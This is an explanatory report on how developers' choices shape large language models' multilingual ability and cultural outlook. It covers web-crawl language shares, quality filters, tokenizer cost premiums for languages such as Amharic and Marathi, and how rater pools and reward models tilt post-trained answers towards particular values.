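# How AI developers shape the language and cultural outlook of their models

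## How an organisation's choices enter a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which piece is likely to come next and adding it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen all work this way, and many translation, tutoring and office products run on the same kind of model. Most firms that sell these products pay to use or download a model from its developer, the organisation that trained and released it, rather than training their own.

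Such a shared model is usually called a *foundation model*. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It also warned that the adapted models inherit the defects of the original. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes a supply chain in which data, labour, code, energy and hardware go into the model, and distribution channels carry it to the applications that people use. A weakness in Bengali, or a tendency to assume an American reader, may therefore appear in products whose makers did not choose it.

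### From raw text to released model

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. One exception is Apertus, a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, two Swiss universities and the Swiss supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation in enough detail to follow every stage of training. Its developers' aim of covering many languages and cultures is unusual, but the sequence of training steps is ordinary.

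Developers collect more text than their staff could read, mostly from web pages, so they use software to decide which documents to keep. For the multilingual part of the Apertus 1.5 data, this software was a classifier, a program that learns from examples of good and poor documents and then scores new ones. The team kept the best-scoring tenth of the documents in each of the 100 languages with the most data; an earlier version of the filter covered only 20 languages. Deciding what counts as a good document has cultural consequences. The team included question-and-answer material among its good examples, so clear explanations probably score better than folk tales or forum arguments. Developers also choose the cut-off. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation, describes a looser cut-off early in training (the best 33%) and a stricter one later (the best 10%). A strict cut-off is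 more practical in English than in a low-resource language, which has little digital text however many people speak it.

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and gives each a number. A common method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words in the sample become single tokens, while words from a language that hardly occurs there remain in fragments. The developer's choice of sample therefore determines which languages the model handles in large pieces. This choice tends to last. Apertus 1.0 had a vocabulary of 131,072 entries, and when Xu and colleagues roughly doubled it for version 1.5, they added entries only for images and sound.

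Pretraining comes next and is by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and common opinions from this text. The developer chooses how much of each kind of text to include and in what order. During the first two stages of training for Apertus 1.5, filtered multilingual web pages supplied 20.1% of the text-only tokens. In the third stage, which the team reserved for higher-quality data, that share fell to 14.4%, while mathematics and code rose from 15% to about 41%. Another organisation might have used those tokens for Swahili newspapers. Accidents also affect the mixture. The team's first run of the smaller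 model left out the best English web pages, the code and the mathematics because the files were scattered across personal directories and the launch scripts found only some of them. The team discarded the run and started again.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well answer a question with more questions. Developers can also continue training an existing model to predict text, usually to strengthen a chosen language or subject. This is called continued pretraining. Apertus 1.5 was made this way, by training Apertus 1.0 on up to 4 trillion tokens beyond its original 15 trillion.

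Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, or chat model. Developers generally train the model to imitate example answers and to favour whichever of several answers a judge prefers. They also reward it for correct output that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. Apertus 1.5 learned from 3.7 million example conversations in text, about a quarter of them from general multilingual collections. A further 15% came from regional sources, including 46,078 examples in the varieties of Romansh and 2,674 in Swiss German dialects.

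At this stage, a model's outlook depends most on whose judgement defines a good answer. Other developers' models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, generated many of the Apertus training examples, and a Qwen model scored the new model's answers for helpfulness. The project, which is presented as an alternative to dependence on a few providers, therefore took part of its standard for a good answer from them. It is hard to say how much this affected the model's viewpoint, because much of the borrowed material concerned mathematics and following instructions exactly. A short final stage then adjusted the smaller of the two Apertus models towards a published charter, an example of the written rules that developers use.

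After training, a model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or a company deploying the model places before the user's message. The default system prompt for Apertus 1.5 is two sentences long and gives the model's name, its maker and the kinds of input it accepts. A system prompt could also set the reply language or the name to use for a disputed territory, and changing it requires no training. Public chatbots may also have filters around the model. The same model can therefore answer differently in an app than on a researcher's own computer.

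Testing influences earlier stages of development, including the choice of training text. Xu and colleagues admitted a new text source only if a small trial model scored better with it on their standard set of tests or, for specialised sources such as law, on tests of that subject. Public rankings also put pressure on developers. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists a multilingual test, Global-MMLU-Lite, among the additional evaluations outside the index, so doing better on it does not raise a model's index score. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) makes the philosophical argument that benchmarks help to shape what models appear to be.

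### Base models and starting models

What others can do with a model after its release depends on what the developer shares. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that developers anywhere could download it, run it and adapt it for research or products. A few organisations also publish their training data and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, call such releases fully open and include Apertus and their own Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States.

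A starting model is an existing model that another organisation trains further. It need not be a base model, which is one that has only been pretrained. The model lists in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) include an example. The French company Mistral released Mistral 7B as a base model. Hugging Face, the New York company that runs the main platform for sharing open models, then used it as the starting model for Zephyr, a chat model it made through post-training. Mistral chose the pretraining text and Hugging Face chose the post-training, so Zephyr's outlook cannot be attributed to either company alone. When the starting model is itself a chat model, the new organisation inherits the earlier post-training as well as the pretraining text. Many regional models, which are built or adapted for the languages of a particular country or region, begin from another developer's model.

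### Ability, knowledge and values

Studies often confuse a model's ability in a language, its knowledge of a culture and the viewpoint it expresses, but readers can infer little about the others from a good score on one. Suppose a woman in Cairo asks a chatbot to write a letter of condolence in Arabic. Her request tests its language ability. If she asks what Egyptians eat at the spring festival of Sham el-Nessim, she is testing its cultural knowledge, and there is a right answer, which includes salted fish. If she asks whether divorce is ever justifiable, there is no right answer, and the reply expresses a viewpoint. A model could handle the first two requests well and still answer the third as a typical American would.

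"Values" here means the positions that a model's answers express, whether or not the model believes them. A model's default viewpoint is also distinct from its ability to imitate other viewpoints. A model asked what most Egyptians think about divorce may report the survey results accurately, which shows knowledge of Egyptian opinion. Its default viewpoint appears in what it writes about divorce when the prompt doesn't mention Egypt.

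Researchers use "cultural alignment" to mean the match between a model's answers and those of people from a given country or group, but its exact meaning depends on how it is measured. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) prompt a model to imagine a survey of random people on a topic and write out the replies, in Danish for example, without naming Denmark. For each topic, they record the share of imagined respondents in favour and the share of real Danes in favour, taken from large international surveys. Alignment is the rank correlation between these two sets of shares across topics. It equals 1 when the model and the population rank the topics in the same order of popularity, and is near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

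A model can get a perfect score of this kind while badly understating how strongly a population leans for or against a topic. For example, if 80%, 50% and 20% of people support three topics, a model whose imagined respondents support them at rates of 60%, 50% and 40% scores perfectly. A high score against Denmark is also weak evidence of a Danish outlook until someone has compared it with the score against the United States, because most pairs of countries correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95 in the survey data that Rystrøm and colleagues use. Other studies measure distances between answers, or positions on a map of world values, so their figures are not interchangeable with these scores.

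### Where a difference between two models can come from

Now suppose that a Californian chatbot and a Chinese one answer the divorce question differently. Four things could be at work.

- Text that all developers share. Much pretraining text comes from the same public copies of the web. Shared text cannot by itself set two models apart when both get the same question in the same language, but it can explain why they agree, and why both are far from the people of some third country.
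- Text that one developer selected. This covers the filters, the proportions, and any material that competitors lack.
- Post-training by that developer, including its example answers, its raters or judging models, and its written rules.
- The prompting language, the language in which someone puts the question. A model may draw on different material when the question arrives in Chinese, whoever made it.

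Studies of these effects differ in which of the four they can separate, and this explains many of the apparent contradictions between them.

| What the researchers compare | What they can separate | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models from several developers, in one language | The developer's overall influence from the shared text | Selected text and post-training |
| One chat model in several languages | The prompting language from the developer | Whether the effect comes from shared text, selected text or post-training in each language |
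| A base model and the chat model made from it | Post-training from pretraining | Shared text and selected text |
| Copies of one starting model after training on different texts | The added text from everything else | Whether the same text would act alike in a full pretraining run |

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) varies both the country a model comes from and the prompting language, so it can separate the effects of the two. It cannot separate the effects of a Chinese developer's choice of text from those of its post-training, because that requires intermediate versions of the model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of post-training, compares six open-weight base models from four developers with their finished versions, and follows the change stage by stage for three of them. The Olmo 3 family allows another comparison. Ettinger and colleagues trained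 one base model into separate versions for step-by-step reasoning and for ordinary chat, so differences between the two cannot come from the pretraining text.

Researchers can make such comparisons only when the developer releases the base model. Alibaba did not release one for Qwen 3 32B, and outside researchers cannot run the test on the closed American models. Base models also do not take questions the way assistants do, so researchers have to word the questions differently, and the wording itself can change the answers.

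Rystrøm and colleagues try to work around the missing base models by prompting in Danish, a language written almost only by Danes. If a model's values come from its pretraining text, Danish prompts should bring out Danish values, but if they come from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should lean American. The reasoning is ingenious but a little loose, since plenty of Danish text online is translated from English or about American affairs.

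### Who develops the leading models, and who builds on them

At the end of 2026, the strongest models come mostly from a few firms in the United States. In the Artificial Analysis ranking of 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, and Google followed with 50. The best open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored 32. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but the company had not yet released the model's weights. The gap looks smaller on other tests. *Hugging Face最新报告*, a summary of a Hugging Face report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), puts leading open models two to five months behind closed ones.

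Chinese open models overtook American ones only in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Their lead is partly a result of policy. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, while the leading American firms mostly sell access.

Many developers now build on Chinese open models. Alibaba's models were downloaded 3 billion times in a six-month period, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Estimates of how many models people have made from Alibaba's Qwen range from more than 170,000 in the Hugging Face report to over 300,000 in Alibaba's own statement. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released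 in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to another Hugging Face report, which the financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Many of these were only conversions to a smaller file or a particular chip, which should leave a model's answers much the same. The same report found that 1.5% of the model collections on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

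## Which languages are in the training text, and what they cost to process

Pretraining text, which adapted models inherit, comes mostly from the web. The usual source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, and anyone can inspect it.

### Languages in the web crawl

Common Crawl publishes language statistics for its crawls. A program called Compact Language Detector 2 lists up to three languages for each HTML page, and the statistics count the one it lists first. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' command of 30 languages, compares languages' shares of the March 2026 crawl with their numbers of speakers, including second-language speakers. The table shows some of these languages. Its last column gives each language's share divided by its number of speakers,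 scaled so that English is 100.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 100 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 162 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 167 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 17 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 30 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 420 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 6 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 375 |
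| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.8 |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Czech has about an eighth as many speakers as Tamil but more than 20 times as many pages. Tagalog has 80 million speakers but roughly a quarter as many pages as Icelandic, because people in the Philippines mostly use English online. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, come last among the 30 with 0.0001% each, which would be about 2,000 pages in a crawl the size of October's.

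These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Burkert and colleagues warn that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Each page counts equally, whether it contains a long article or a single caption. The crawler also skips websites that opt out of crawling, so its sample of the web is skewed. Estimates of how much Chinese there is online depend heavily on which sites are counted. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, a set of partly estimated figures from an observatory of languages on the internet, puts Chinese at 19% of all web pages, close to English at 20%, and Hindi at 3.8%. On the million most visited sites, it puts Chinese at only 2.8%.

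Ready-made training collections are more heavily English than the crawl. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) measured the datasets on Hugging Face by volume. English-only datasets made up 57.4%, and multilingual datasets that include English another 29.8%. Chinese-only datasets made up 1.0%, although 14.3% of the world's people speak Chinese. Developers' demand may be shifting slightly away from English-only datasets, which account for 79.4% of all downloads to date but 67.6% of those in November 2025. Most of the difference went to multilingual datasets that include English.

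When a language makes up a small share of the training text, that text can also come from a narrow range of sources. In FineWeb-2, a public multilingual collection, state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages but 0.2% of the Chinese ones, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

### What developers disclose

Few developers publish how much text in each language they keep from their web crawls. The report on the first Apertus model gives more detail than most. About 40% of the model's training tokens were in languages other than English, and the text came from more than 1,800 languages. The figure for version 1.5 is about half as large, but it covers only filtered multilingual web pages, so the total non-English share may not have halved.

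OpenEuroLLM, a project co-funded by the European Union, was designed for Europe's languages and has its own tokenizer, but it trained its *Prelude 9B* model mostly on English and technical material. According to the announcement, the base model, released in December 2026, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the mix, and all the other languages share the remaining 20%. Split evenly, that would be just under 60 billion tokens for each language, or 0.6% of the total. The project's own pages differ on the details. One page counts 36 languages and gives English alone as about 80%, while the model card includes code and mathematics in the 80%, like the announcement. The card also explains that the 36 languages appear in the data under 41 codes because Norwegian, for example, has two written standards.

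Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, instead trained its 30-billion-parameter model TildeOpen in three stages. It drew equally on every language in the first stage, in proportion to the available text in the second, and equally again in the third. Latvian therefore gets as much exposure as English in the first and last stages, but because there are fewer Latvian documents, the model sees the same ones more often. TildeOpen was trained on 2 trillion tokens in total, a fifth as many as Prelude.

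Other developers disclose less. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a total of 36 trillion tokens and lists 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 for the previous generation. It doesn't break the total down by language, so readers can't tell whether Javanese supplied ten billion tokens or ten million. Meta reported that nearly 90% of the training text for Llama 2 (2023) was English, and that about 8% of the tokens for Llama 3 were multilingual. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models lead the rankings, do not publish a language breakdown, so outsiders can't inspect the language mix behind the models that most people use.

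### What filters remove

Software discards most pages between the crawl and the final mix, and it discards some kinds of writing at higher rates than others. The first risk is mislabelling, because developers sort pages by language before they judge quality, and the sorting programs are least accurate where they had few training examples. Common Crawl's detector distinguishes 160 languages, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), built with groups from the language communities, tests such programs on web text in 109 languages.

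A mislabelled collection may contain little or no text in the language it is named for. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) hand-checked samples from 205 single-language collections in five widely used public datasets. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Low-resource languages had the worst problems. A developer who counts languages by their labels could therefore list a language that is barely in the data.

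Quality filters can also remove one variety of a language more than another. This happened in C4, a collection of English web pages that Google made from a 2019 crawl and used to train its T5 model. One of Google's filters deleted every page containing any word from a list of obscene or sexual terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, reconstructed what this filter had removed and ran a dialect classifier over the pages. The filter had deleted 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Very little of the first two varieties remained in the finished collection, with African American English making up 0.07% of it.

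The dialect classifier makes mistakes, and a word list is cruder than the trained classifiers that developers now use. But a trained classifier can have a similar effect if its examples of good pages are all in the standard language, because a well-informed page in dialect will then tend to score lower. Apertus keeps the best-scoring tenth within each language, so Swahili pages don't have to compete with English ones, but pages in a Swahili dialect still have to compete with pages in standard Swahili.

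### How a tokenizer treats rare scripts

A tokenizer then splits the filtered text into tokens. Developers usually build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common pairs in a sample of text. Many current tokenizers start from bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, so the vocabulary begins with the 256 possible bytes. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a letter in Devanagari (the script of Hindi and Marathi) or Ethiopic (the script of Amharic) takes three. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", which can then merge with "e" to form "the". OpenAI stopped merging when the vocabulary reached 100,277 entries for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-4o.

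If the sample contains a thousand English words for every Amharic one, a pair of letters as common in Amharic as "th" is in English will appear a thousandth as often. The program will merge that pair only after it has merged English pairs a thousand times rarer than "th", and by then most everyday English words will have their own entries. If the vocabulary fills up first, Amharic words stay split into fragments. The greeting *selam* has three letters in Ethiopic script, stored as nine bytes, and could take as many as nine tokens, while "hello" takes one.

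In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran 11 tokenizers on the same professionally translated sentences. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-5 needed 1.22 tokens per word for English and 8.97 for Amharic, a ratio of 7.36, which Somide calls the premium. The median premium on this tokenizer was 1.88 among the 19 African languages in the main comparison, and none of them needed fewer tokens per word than English on any of the 11 tokenizers. Script made the largest difference. Bambara in Latin letters needed 2.41 tokens per word, while text in N'Ko, an alphabet created for Bambara and its close relatives, needed 10.86. European languages vary less. The highest figures in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) were about 3.1 tokens per word, for Greek and Maltese.

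Developers can reduce the gap. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 entries and trained on ten times as many multilingual tokens. The average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24. On Google's Gemma 4, with 262,000 entries, the Amharic premium is 2.47. Somide's figures suggest that the choice of sample matters at least as much as vocabulary size, though he attributes much of the improvement to size. GPT-5's vocabulary is about as large as Llama 4's, but its average premium for the two Ethiopic-script languages is more than twice as high. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has the lowest premium of all for N'Ko, with only 152,000 entries.

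Some experimental models skip the tokenizer and read characters or bytes directly. This removes the advantage of languages that were common in the tokenizer's sample, but it makes sequences longer, and scripts that need three bytes per letter remain at a disadvantage in models that read bytes. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could still be more than four times as long in one language as in another when encoded for such models. With ordinary tokenizers of that time, it could be up to fifteen times as long.

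### Price, speed and room for text

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, so text that splits into more tokens costs more. Ahia and colleagues showed this for 22 languages in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), but tokenizers have changed a good deal since.

The cleanest recent measurement is in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026). It uses a parity ratio:

P = tokens for a set of sentences in a language ÷ tokens for the same sentences in English

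Marathi has about 99 million speakers in western India. The older GPT-4 tokenizer cuts an English passage into 101 tokens and its Marathi translation into 510. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts the same two texts into 100 and 182 tokens. P, the ratio of Marathi to English tokens, therefore fell from about 5 to 1.82. For Hindi, it fell from 4.78 to 1.57.

At the same price per token, a Marathi speaker now pays 82% more than an English speaker for the same content. Models write one token at a time, so an equivalent answer also takes about 82% longer to appear. Less text fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. A window just large enough for a 100-page contract in English holds 55 pages of the Marathi translation. With GPT-4's tokenizer, it would have held 20 pages.

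Somide calculates that a service answering a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out, would cost $182,669 a year in English and $1,345,279 in Amharic at the GPT-5 prices he uses. A window of 128,000 tokens holds 105,108 English words or 14,272 Amharic ones. These figures overstate the gap because they treat one Amharic word as equivalent to one English word, but Amharic often uses a single word for an English phrase such as "for his house". If the Amharic version of a text has a quarter fewer words, the real multiplier is about 5.5 rather than 7.36. The premium for Zulu and other languages with long words may also be smaller when whole sentences are compared. The parity ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on word counts.

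Having twice as many tokens per word comes closer to doubling the training cost than to quadrupling it. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates a fourfold increase because the work grows with the square of the length of the text, but only the part of the computation that compares each token with the earlier ones grows that way. Developers also train on stretches of fixed length, 4,096 tokens for most of Prelude's training, so a text with twice the tokens mostly fills twice as many stretches.

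A language with plenty of training text can still need many tokens on some models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared models on natively written text in the official languages of the European Union. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used on average 50% more tokens than the median model. The excess was smallest in Bulgarian, at 11%, and largest in German, at 92%. Anthropic says the tokenizer it has used since Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier Claude models did. Prices per token differ between companies, so a German customer can't tell from these counts alone which model is cheaper.

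Somide compared the premiums of 15 African languages with GPT-4o's published scores on knowledge, inference and mathematics tests, and found no correlation (0.04 on a scale from –1 to 1). GPT-4o averaged only 37% in Wolof, which has a premium of 1.52, but 59% in Amharic, which has a premium of 7.36. Somide attributes the premiums to script and word structure, and the accuracy to the amount of training text. The sample is small, and Amharic is the only language in it with a non-Latin script. Somide also concludes that builders can switch to a model with a more efficient tokenizer without any predictable loss of quality. His data don't support that, because they compare languages within one model, and changing the tokenizer means changing the model.

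### English inside the model

If most of the training text is English, a model might process other languages by way of English. Several studies have looked for this inside models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. A technique called the logit lens uses the list from a middle layer to show which word the model would predict if processing stopped there.

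*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined the predictions in Llama 2's middle layers during tasks that didn't involve English, such as translating a French word into Chinese. In those layers, the English word was often the most likely prediction, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer. The researchers suggested that the model represents concepts in a form of its own, which is closer to English than to other languages. They did not conclude that it translates everything into English.

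Llama 2's training text was almost all English, so the result might have been specific to that model. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?*, found a similar pattern in newer models writing French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, mainly for words that carry meaning. They also tried steering, which means adding numbers to a model's internal state to push its output towards a topic. Steering worked better with numbers derived from English text than with numbers derived from text in the language the model was writing. This result does not depend on the logit lens, which is biased towards English. The lens can only show entries from the model's vocabulary, where English has many whole words and most other languages have fragments.

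Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) used a more detailed method, tracing which internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, led to each of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the reply. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "small" with the one for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language. However, the shared features connected more directly to English words, and the other languages depended more on features that redirected the output. This evidence fits a shared representation with English as the default better than a purely English one.

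None of these experiments tested a model's opinions on contested topics. Representing *mariage* and "marriage" in nearly the same way does not determine whether a model's answers will approve of divorce. Shared concepts might carry American associations into French or Chinese, which would help explain an American outlook in other languages. But a model could equally use a shared concept of divorce and express different opinions about it depending on the language of the prompt. Researchers would need to compare a model's answers across languages to find out which happens.

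### From shares to answers

Translation quality is more closely correlated with the amount of training text than any other model ability is. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold increase in pages went with a roughly similar gain in quality. They still put Korean and Arabic in the best-resourced group, above Czech, which has more pages than either, because the major developers give Korean and Arabic dedicated post-training. They also found that with each new generation of models, low-resource languages are catching up. Common Crawl has changed much less, and English still makes up about two-fifths of it.

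A language's share of the training text is an even weaker guide to a model's viewpoint, because it doesn't show who wrote the text or what it says. Arabic pages include Egyptian newspapers, Gulf government sites, sermons and translated manuals for American software, which all count equally towards Arabic's 0.65% share. More manuals would raise that share without adding anything about Arab opinion.

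## Who writes the rules and who rates the answers

A base model can produce many viewpoints because people with many viewpoints wrote the text it learned from. Post-training makes some of those viewpoints far more likely than others. Developers do this with ratings, which show what people prefer, and with written rules for how the model should behave.

### How ratings become behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt with two or more answers and choose the one they like best. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads an answer and gives it a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the rewards until the difference between two of them predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

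probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred, and a lead of 0.62 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 65%. The chat model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, because a model trained only to maximize reward tends to produce strange answers that score well but read badly. Some newer methods use the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

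Pooling ratings can hide a minority's preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Meta, includes the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer offers comfort through faith, and the other is secular. Suppose that 90 Americans and 10 Indians rate them, and that 70% of the Americans prefer the secular answer while 80% of the Indians prefer the religious one. The secular answer gets 63 + 2 = 65 votes and the religious one gets 35. The reward model gets no information about who voted, so it learns only the 65–35 split.

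If the chat model starts by giving each answer half the time, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

odds of the secular answer after training = (65 ÷ 35)^(1/β)

β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the model gives the secular answer 65% of the time, just as the raters would. With β = 0.1, it gives the religious answer, which most of the Indian raters wanted, about once in 489 replies. Had the developer recruited 50 people from each country, the religious answer would have won by 55 votes to 45, and training with β = 0.1 would make the model give it 88% of the time. The developer's choice of raters decides which answer has the majority, and a weak penalty makes the model give that answer much more often than the raters chose it. Real training rarely reaches this theoretical optimum, and a chat model may still mention faith if the user does so first.

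### Who the raters were

OpenAI published a good deal about its early raters. Twenty-one of the raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) answered a voluntary survey. They came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American.

InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, learned from about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI chose them partly by how well they handled sensitive prompts and partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. They mostly spoke English, and almost all the instructions in the data were in English. Of the 19 who answered a survey, only 17% were American, while 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. The ratings could still reflect an American outlook, because OpenAI wrote the guidelines on what counted as helpful, truthful and harmless,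 and selected people who shared its researchers' judgement.

Ordinary users are a newer source of ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper about whose culture such feedback reflects, reports that people in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers by January 2024. This probably widened the range of opinion, but people who click a rating button are self-selected, and OpenAI had disclosed little about how it collected feedback.

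Other developers have been no more open. Ten leading developers scored an average of 17% for disclosures about labour in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose criteria included the countries where data workers live. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models (2025) states that workers hired through data platforms helped to select preferred answers, but does not give their countries or languages. Outsiders therefore know roughly as little about the leading models' raters as about the language mix.

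*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a public collection, shows what developers could gather by recruiting more widely. Researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from many countries, including samples that matched the British and American censuses. Participants talked with 21 models, often about values and controversies, and the researchers linked every rating to the rater's profile. People in different regions ranked the models differently, so a developer who asked only Americans could have ended up with a different top-ranked model.

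Zhang and colleagues followed with Community Alignment, for which people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared answers in their own languages. The researchers compare Community Alignment with PRISM and with a set of ratings that Anthropic published in 2022.

| | Anthropic's collection (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
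| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |

At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The two older collections had one rater per prompt, so researchers can't tell a minority view from a mistake. But Community Alignment's raters come from only five countries, none of them in Africa, East Asia or the Arab world.

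### The answers raters can choose from

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, which usually come from a model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this restricts the result. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was a Llama model's unedited answer. The researchers had edited the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

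The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely in English. Nearly all the answers were secular and self-expressive, within a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

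The 41% figure is rough. People picked from a short list while the models wrote freely, and GPT-4o judged where the models' answers fell. The main analysis also leaves out every case where a person chose the unedited Llama answer. If those people were content with chatbots' usual outlook, leaving out their choices makes the gap look larger than it is.

There is stronger evidence that asking a model for a set of varied answers widens the range of values it expresses. When the researchers took four answers from one model in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. When they asked the model in a single request for four responses that represent diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

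The difference also affected training. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always favours one value, and trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary answers, even a mixture from 21 models, the trained versions expressed the chosen value hardly more than the originals did. With the deliberately varied answers, the judge preferred the trained version in about 70–90% of comparisons. A developer could therefore recruit raters in fifty countries and still learn little about what they want if all the answers they rate have the same outlook.

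### What developers write down

Models now do some of the raters' work by applying written rules, because a model can judge thousands of answers in the time a person needs for one. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. When the current version appeared in January, Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text directly in training to generate examples and rank responses.

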